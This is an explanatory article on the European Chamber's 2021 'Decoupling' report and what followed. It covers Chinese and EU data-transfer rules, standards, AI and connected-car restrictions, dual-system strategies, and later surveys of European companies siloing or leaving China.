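Unclear rules were often a bigger problem than outright bans. Chinese law treated personal information and "important data" differently from ordinary business data, but did not define the categories clearly. Many companies kept even ordinary industrial data in China to be safe. In the small survey on data, 19 per cent of respondents had postponed or abandoned projects because of China's rules on personal information, and another 34 per cent were considering it.

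Europe was also adding barriers. In July 2020, the EU's highest court ruled in Schrems II that companies sending personal data abroad under standard contracts must check that the destination offers protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Chamber saw that the ruling could end the Chinese companies' advantage, since Chinese authorities have broad access to data. In a separate report on the internet, MERICS also describes the EU's privacy rules as a possible source of fragmentation, but considers China's barriers stricter and more pervasive.

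China's rules on sending data abroad became stricter and then looser. From September 2022, companies had to pass a government security assessment before many kinds of transfer. In March 2024 the regulator exempted companies that send abroad the ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Companies that send the information of between 100,000 and one million people need a standard contract or a certificate, and those that send more need a security assessment. The limits are lower for sensitive information. The regulator also said that companies need not treat data as "important" unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

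A European manufacturer with 50,000 Chinese customers can now send their names and addresses to its headquarters fairly easily. A company with several million still needs government approval, and the Chamber's example involved data on that many customers.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies have found it harder to take data out of Europe. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly because it had let staff in China access European users' data without ensuring equivalent protection. The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok appealed. The Chamber had described a European company with two pools of data competing against a Chinese company with one, but Chinese companies increasingly have two as well.

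### Research and standards

European companies wanted to do research in China because of its engineers, its fast-moving market and its data. In the Chamber's 2020 business confidence survey, 40 per cent of respondents rated China's research environment better than the world average. But 26 per cent were unwilling to bring new technology there because they worried about intellectual property and related problems. Aerospace companies had paused plans to expand research because China's new export controls might stop them from taking the results out of the country.

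Drug companies wanted to include Chinese patients in global clinical trials, but they could use human genetic material from China only in joint projects with Chinese partners, who had to be given access to all the data. Some feared that their Chinese laboratories would end up developing medicines only for China.

Technical standards could have a similar effect, because a product that meets one country's standards may need redesigning for another. Of the 30 companies in the standards survey, 62.5 per cent said their access to Chinese standard-setting had improved, but only 24 per cent had full access. The most common obstacles were unclear procedures, missing information and a lack of voting rights. The European Chamber noted that these problems were old and did not seem to come from the trade war.

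Chinese standards differed little from international ones for chemicals and machinery, but they differed more in industries that China led or wanted to lead. China's standards for electric cars, for instance, tended to change every year, while carmakers were used to planning five years ahead.

Telecoms could become a more serious case. Excluding Ericsson and Nokia from China would add to worries that 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, will split into Chinese and Western versions, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*.

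### Where AI comes in

*Decoupling* does not treat AI as a separate layer. The South China Morning Post listed AI among the report's "rapidly growing concerns", but the report gives that grade to data and standards. It discusses AI mainly as a technology that needs data, that governments might restrict, and that is used in Chinese cars.

Self-driving cars are the report's most developed example. Engineers train these systems on recordings of roads and traffic, and more data generally speeds up development and improves the results. Carmakers with small sales in China mostly built one global system and adapted it to each region, so they needed to move data across borders and had more to lose from data rules. Those with large sales there had mostly built separate systems for China from scratch. They had already paid for much of the separation and could continue even if the data stayed in the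 country.

AI also appears in the report's lists of export controls. One table lists technologies that the US Commerce Department was considering for control, including neural networks, computer vision, language processing and AI chips. The department had published this list for consultation in 2018 and never controlled most of the technologies on it. China added AI technologies to its export control catalogue in August 2020, including personalised recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses.

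European carmakers wanted to work with Chinese companies that were strong in AI, 5G, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. They did not know whether the US would let in cars containing this technology. They also expected the Chinese government and Chinese customers to push them towards Huawei's Harmony operating system, which could cause problems in other markets. Some were preparing to switch to open-source software to reduce the risk.

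The report does not cover frontier AI models, AI safety or the computing power needed to train large models. It came out nearly two years before ChatGPT, and its survey of companies had no questions about AI.

### Connected cars and AI services since 2021

The worry about Chinese technology in cars proved correct. In January 2025 BIS banned the import and sale of passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian technology. The ban covers software for automated driving and for communicating with the outside world from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030. It can also apply to software written by a European carmaker's Chinese subsidiary. But it excludes lidar and radar sensors and most open-source software, so carmakers do not have to remove all Chinese technology.

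Tesla has had an even more awkward data problem. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China would not let the company send its driving videos abroad, and that the US would not let it train its system in China. Tesla had turned to public internet videos of Chinese roads instead. The Chamber had expected data rules to keep the recordings in China, but had not considered that American rules might also prevent training there.

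Companies as well as governments caused the split in AI services. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules, and many also need a security assessment. A European company that wants to offer a chatbot in China and elsewhere will therefore usually need a Chinese model for China and another model for its other markets.

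European regulators have acted against Chinese AI services over data protection. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, and in June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing its app from their German stores. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for others to download. A European company can run one on its own servers without sending data to China, even if DeepSeek's own service is unavailable in Europe.

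Governments have done less to restrict the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule requiring licences to export the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

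## How did businesses and others react, and what have companies done since?

According to Cañada Amela and colleagues, companies that expected to lose Chinese technology in America, or American technology in China, saw two ways to keep selling in both markets. With dual systems, a company runs one supply chain and research operation for China and another for the rest of the world. With a flexible architecture, it builds a common product from parts that both markets accept and develops swappable versions of the rest.

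Suppose a European carmaker sells the same model in China and the US, with self-driving software written by a Chinese company. The US government then bars the software, as it has done since the report came out.

| | Dual systems | Flexible architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Body, seats and brakes | Separate engineering and suppliers | Shared |
| Self-driving software and its computer | Separate | Separate |
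| Links between the software and the rest of the car | Separate | One design that fits both versions |
| Testing | Two full programmes | Shared, except for the self-driving system |

A carmaker with dual systems could still share harmless parts such as door handles and exhausts, so the table shows the extreme case.

In an invented example, the model costs 1 billion euros to develop, including 200 million for the self-driving system. Full duplication would add another 1 billion. The flexible architecture would instead add 250 million, of which 200 million pays for the second self-driving system and 50 million for making the two interchangeable. If the carmaker sells 500,000 of these cars in China and recovers the extra cost there, full duplication adds 2,000 euros per car and the flexible architecture adds 500. If it sells only 50,000, they add 20,000 and 5,000.

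The advantage of the flexible architecture shrinks whenever a government restricts another part. If the carmaker also has to split entertainment and communication systems worth 300 million, the extra cost rises from 250 million to 550 million. Chamber members liked the idea but admitted it was fragile, because it depended on stable relations between China, the US and the EU. Cañada Amela and colleagues considered it the better choice for carmakers, although in that passage they mistakenly called it "dual architecture".

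Chemical companies could more easily afford dual systems, since many made the same products in large volumes for years. Banks had no good option. They ran centralised computer systems and considered outsourcing too risky, and the smaller ones did too little business in China to pay for a second system. Some of the smaller banks were already indicating that they might have to leave.

### Business class, economy class and cargo hold

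The pressure on a company also depended on what China wanted from its industry. Cañada Amela and colleagues sorted companies into three groups, which they named after parts of an aircraft.

| Group | Main industries | How China treated them |
|---|---|---|
| Business class | Chip technology, software, chemicals, machinery | Encouraged them to expand, because it needed their technology |
| Economy class | Cars and most other open sectors | Let them in, but saw them as replaceable |
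| Cargo hold | Telecoms and digital services | Squeezed them out or confined them to small roles |

Cars were in economy class even though China had made the industry a priority for a decade. China had carmakers of its own, and losing foreign car technology would not have disabled other industries the way losing foreign chips would have.

Software fits the scheme less well, since Chinese officials could want a company's technology while its customers distrusted the company because of its nationality. One industrial software company in business class was seeking prominent Chinese contracts to reassure other customers, as telecoms companies were.

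Jacob Gunter, one of the nine authors, later moved from the Chamber to MERICS and helped to revise the scheme. *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025) places each company according to how strategic its technology is and how far it is ahead of Chinese rivals. A company in "business class" needs to keep its lead, because once a Chinese rival is good enough, officials favour the rival in the market and the foreign company moves straight to the "cargo hold". Companies with less strategic technology have safer prospects, because officials have less reason to replace them.

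The revised scheme is more useful because it explains how a company's treatment can change. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter see some industrial machinery, industrial software and older types of chips moving towards the "cargo hold" category. The 2021 scheme had put all three industries in "business class".

### Advice to companies and governments

Cañada Amela and colleagues found that people in the same company often disagreed about how serious decoupling was. They advised companies to set up a task force at headquarters, with counterparts in their main markets, and to plan for several scenarios. They also advised companies to check their whole supply chain for critical inputs, audit their software and networked equipment, and compare the cost of dual systems with that of a flexible architecture. Finally, they recommended that companies lobby governments together through bodies such as chambers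 of commerce, a recommendation in which the European Chamber has an interest.

The closing chapter gives separate lists of recommendations for the EU and China and one for "all sides", but none for the US. It advised the EU to:

- review the risks to its supplies of critical inputs across all member states;
- consider a body with the functions of an economic security council;
- work with countries such as Japan, India and the UK;
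- prepare to support European companies if China retaliated against restrictions on its technology.

The report recommended that China narrow its self-reliance campaign, explain terms such as "autonomous and controllable", and stop using export controls as a threat. It also recommended that all governments agree on a common way to rate the security risks of new technologies, so that restrictions would match the risk.

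The advice to companies was practical and mostly inexpensive to follow. *Decoupling* itself gave reason to doubt that Beijing would take the advice addressed to it, since it said foreign governments could probably do little to change Beijing's mind about self-reliance. The common rating system would have required Washington and Beijing to agree on which technologies were dangerous, which they were already fighting over.

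### The reception in January 2021

Jörg Wuttke, the Chamber's president, told reporters "We are on a ride downhill" and saw no "exit ramp", according to Reuters (2021). The Reuters story led with the danger of a digital split and the advice to "prepare for the worst". DW's *European firms unprepared for US-China breakup* (2021) focused its headline on the lack of preparation and reported that companies ranked decoupling below their other challenges.

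Wuttke told DW that the new investment agreement between the EU and China was a step in the right direction but far too small: "you don't fight an amputation with a band-aid". In May 2021 the European Parliament froze ratification of the agreement after China imposed sanctions on several of the Parliament's members.

The German electrical industry association, ZVEI (2021), called the report a "wake-up call" and named standards and data as two of its major concerns. It also quoted Wuttke's assurance that European businesses did not intend to leave: "We are in China for China!" The "in China for China" strategy had shielded many companies from the tariffs, but it made their Chinese operations easier to separate from the rest of the group.

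Chinese state media put more of the blame on Washington. Powell wrote in *Decoupling threatens European firms in China* (2021), published in China Daily, that the American decision to cut off chips had already disrupted some European companies. Powell mentioned China's push for digital self-reliance, but not the barriers that kept foreign companies out of its market.

The Global Times article *Trump's decoupling with China hurts Europe's supply line* (2021) quoted Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies, who said European businesses should take their complaints to the incoming Biden administration. Cui called the Chamber's worries about market access baseless. The article also quoted Wuttke, who wanted both Beijing and Washington to reduce tensions.

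The European Chamber had given China's part much more weight. Its press release described Beijing's selective opening of the economy as a key driver of decoupling that predated the trade war by several years. Gao Feng, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, responded that China had "no intention to decouple from the world". But the report defined decoupling broadly, so closed sectors counted as decoupled whatever China intended.

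### The car-chip rumour

Within days, articles that began on Chinese social media were citing the report to suggest, falsely, that American and European export restrictions had caused the shortage of car chips in December 2020 and that China's car industry would soon be cut off completely. On 19 January the European Chamber (2021) published a correction in English and Chinese. It blamed the shortage on the pandemic's effect on chip production and on recovering demand for cars, and said the shortage had "nothing to do with government restrictions on exports to China".

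The report had described the shortage as accidental and used it to illustrate how "catastrophic" a deliberate cut-off would be. The articles treated the example as evidence that such a cut-off had begun.

The correction did not mention stockpiling by Chinese companies, which the report had given as one of the causes. The Chamber also changed its emphasis five days after the press had told companies to prepare for the worst, quoting a passage from the report that called the loss of a vital component "a far-off, worst-case scenario" for most of them.

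### How many companies have separated their operations

The Chamber now distinguishes between localising and siloing. A company localises when it moves production, purchasing or staff to China, often to cut costs or deliver faster. It silos when it cuts its Chinese operations off from the rest of the group. A company that silos everything in effect runs dual systems, but many silo only some functions, such as data or research.

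In January 2025 the Chamber published a report on the subject, *Siloing and Diversification*, based on interviews and an online survey. The survey was answered by 128 members in August and September 2024, according to The Edge Malaysia (2025). Among companies that made at least 30 per cent of their global sales in China, 86 per cent had "significantly" localised their supply chains. Just over half of all respondents had done so, according to the European Chamber's *EURObiz* (2025). Some companies had to keep American components out of products for China and Chinese components out of products for the US.

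Siloing was expensive and did not always work. Some companies had to replace components they had developed to improve their products, which made the products easier for Chinese competitors to copy or displace. Even then, Chinese buyers might not accept the products as domestic. Jens Eskelund, Wuttke's successor as president, said in the press release that companies compelled to silo were "not following normal, commercial logic" (European Chamber (2025)). The Chamber advised members to set up "decoupling teams" to compare the costs of localising with those of staying connected, according to South China Morning Post's *EU firms in China lament having to silo operations to stay competitive* (2025). These teams are similar to the task force the Chamber had recommended in 2021.

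Like the 2020 survey, this one reached only a small, self-selected part of the membership. The Chamber's annual Business Confidence Survey is better evidence of how common siloing is, because it gets around 500 responses a year, or 44 to 48 per cent of members. *European companies operating in China* (García-Herrero, Storella and Xu, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, uses the survey's data from 2017 to 2025. The share of respondents reporting a disconnection between headquarters and their Chinese operations rose from 16 per cent in 2022 to 31 per cent in 2024, then fell to just under 30 per cent in 2025.

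Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter give 41 per cent for the same 2024 survey. Another chart in the Bruegel paper combines siloing with expansion plans, and its two siloing groups add up to about 42 per cent in 2024. The lower figure probably includes in its total the respondents who did not know or thought the question did not apply, while the higher ones leave them out. By any of these figures, a majority did not report siloing.

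García-Herrero and colleagues found the highest rates of siloing among financial companies, though they had expected more in industries with expensive factories, which are costly to abandon. Car companies had lower rates than the other sectors compared, although their pessimism about profits had risen most. Financial companies can separate more quickly because they have fewer physical assets. The banks interviewed in 2020 had also described strong pressure to move their data and computer systems to China.

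The data can't show what caused the siloing. About 40 per cent of respondents drop out from one year to the next, and only 2 per cent answered in all nine years. Subsidiaries of the same group can also answer separately.

### Where they do their research

Research did not separate as quickly as carmakers had feared. In a 2022 follow-up survey by MERICS and the Chamber, companies reported that their innovation work in China was increasingly integrated with their work elsewhere (MERICS's *China’s innovation ecosystem*).

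By 2025, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter saw two strategies, based on their earlier surveys and interviews and a two-day conference with companies and researchers in December 2024. Many companies with less strategic technology, such as carmakers, were expanding research in China so that their business there could survive on its own. Unlike a factory that depends on imported parts, a Chinese laboratory can keep using the knowledge it has already received if governments later block transfers.

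Companies with strategic technology, which China courts most eagerly, were often the least willing to move there. Many in the chip industry preferred to export to China and keep their core technology at home because they feared both theft and American restrictions. Some companies that had lost most of their Chinese sales still kept laboratories in the country to look for technology they could use elsewhere.

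### Moving in and moving out

More companies have moved supply chains into China than out of it. *EURObiz* gives the figures from the 2024 confidence survey, and *European Firms in China Reevaluate Their Supply Chain Strategies Amid Drawbacks* (Zhang, 2026) gives those from the Chamber's next report on supply chains.

| | 2024 survey | Supply-chain report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving some or all of their supply chains into China | 21% | 26% |
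| Adding suppliers elsewhere or moving supply chains out | 13% | 13% |

In the 2024 survey, only 1 per cent of companies that had reviewed their supply chains or were changing them were moving them out of China completely. The sources do not define this group precisely.

In *EURObiz*, Eskelund wrote that almost as many companies were moving supply chains further out of China as into it. The footnote gives 2024 figures of 21 per cent moving in and 13 per cent adding alternatives or moving out. By the following report, the ratio had widened to two to one. These figures count companies, not the value of what they buy, so one large manufacturer moving out could outweigh several small ones moving in.

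Trade data also show little sign of Europe turning away from Chinese suppliers. By the measure used in Rhodium Group's *Why Isn’t Europe Diversifying from China?* (2024), China gained more EU import market share between 2017 and 2023 than any other country. These figures cover all importers, including companies with no operations in China.

Some Chinese suppliers are moving abroad for their customers. According to Zhang, 47 per cent of Chamber members said their Chinese suppliers were moving operations to other markets, such as Southeast Asia, North America and India. A European company can therefore buy from a factory in Vietnam and still depend on a Chinese supplier.

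The Chamber has also become more worried about the US as a trading partner. The Star's *European firms need to abandon overreliance on China and US* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Chamber advised companies to end their overreliance on both countries, and that some members saw China as the more reliable of the two because of Trump's changing tariffs.

### How many want to leave

García-Herrero and colleagues classed 22 per cent of respondents as "ready to exit" China in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025. A company counted as ready to exit if it was not optimistic about profits or competitiveness, was retrenching, and was moving investment elsewhere or considering it.

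The label "ready to exit" is too strong. In 2025, 36 per cent of respondents did not plan to expand in China and another 26 per cent were unsure. The Bruegel paper counts both groups, 62 per cent in total, as "retrenching". A company could therefore be classed as "ready to exit" if it had doubts about its profits, had not decided whether to expand and was considering an investment in India. The authors acknowledge that they do not know how many of these companies left.

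They also identified companies that were "hedging" by expanding in China while moving investment elsewhere or considering it. The share of companies doing this rose from 7.59 per cent in 2024 to 14.94 per cent in 2025. But the percentages in that chart fit samples of 79 and 87 companies, which would mean an increase from six companies to 13.

Nearly 30 per cent of respondents in 2025 planned to expand in China even though they were not optimistic about profits. Large companies, which can absorb losses for longer, made up 43 per cent of this group, and small ones 15 per cent.

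The mood improved slightly in 2026. In the confidence survey published that May, the share of companies saying business had become harder over the past year fell for the first time since 2021, to 68 per cent (Huld, *European Business in China*). A record 14 per cent had no investments planned in China, yet 94 per cent called it an important place to buy supplies. Denis Depoux of Roland Berger, the consultancy that helps run the survey, warned that companies might simply be suffering from "crisis fatigue" (Caixin, *EU Business Confidence in China Remains Low Despite Modest Improvement, Survey Shows* (2026)).

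### What can be compared with 2020

The Chamber has not repeated the survey behind *Decoupling*. In 2020, 51 per cent of 120 respondents said decoupling was hurting them. The 31 per cent who reported "decoupling" in the 2024 confidence survey were answering a different question, about a split inside their own company. A company can separate its data in this way without losing sales, and export controls can hurt companies that have not separated anything.

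Decoupling ranked last of nine business challenges in the 2020 survey. In a roughly comparable 2026 survey, 45 per cent of companies named geopolitical risks as a key challenge, behind China's slowdown at 57 per cent and private Chinese competitors at 47 per cent. Geopolitics has probably become a bigger worry, but the 2020 survey asked specifically about decoupling and used average ranks instead of counting how many companies chose each answer.

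Results from the annual confidence survey are easier to compare from year to year. Early in 2021, just after *Decoupling* came out, more than two thirds of companies were optimistic about growth in their industry over the next two years, according to García-Herrero and colleagues. The share fell to 29 per cent in 2025 and rose to 35 per cent in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *EU Firms Warm to China Even as Tensions Spiral Over Export Surge* (2026). Much of the fall reflects weak demand and fierce competition in China, so it does not measure the damage from decoupling.

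### Influence on EU policy

The 2021 report asked for an EU-wide review of critical inputs and for solidarity against economic coercion, and some EU policy has since moved in that direction. The EU's 2023 economic security strategy led to risk assessments in four areas: supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology security and economic coercion (Bruegel (2025)).

There is no documented evidence that the report influenced the strategy. When the report appeared, DW noted that the EU was already calling for strategic autonomy and more diverse supply chains. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then gave governments much stronger reasons to examine what they depended on.
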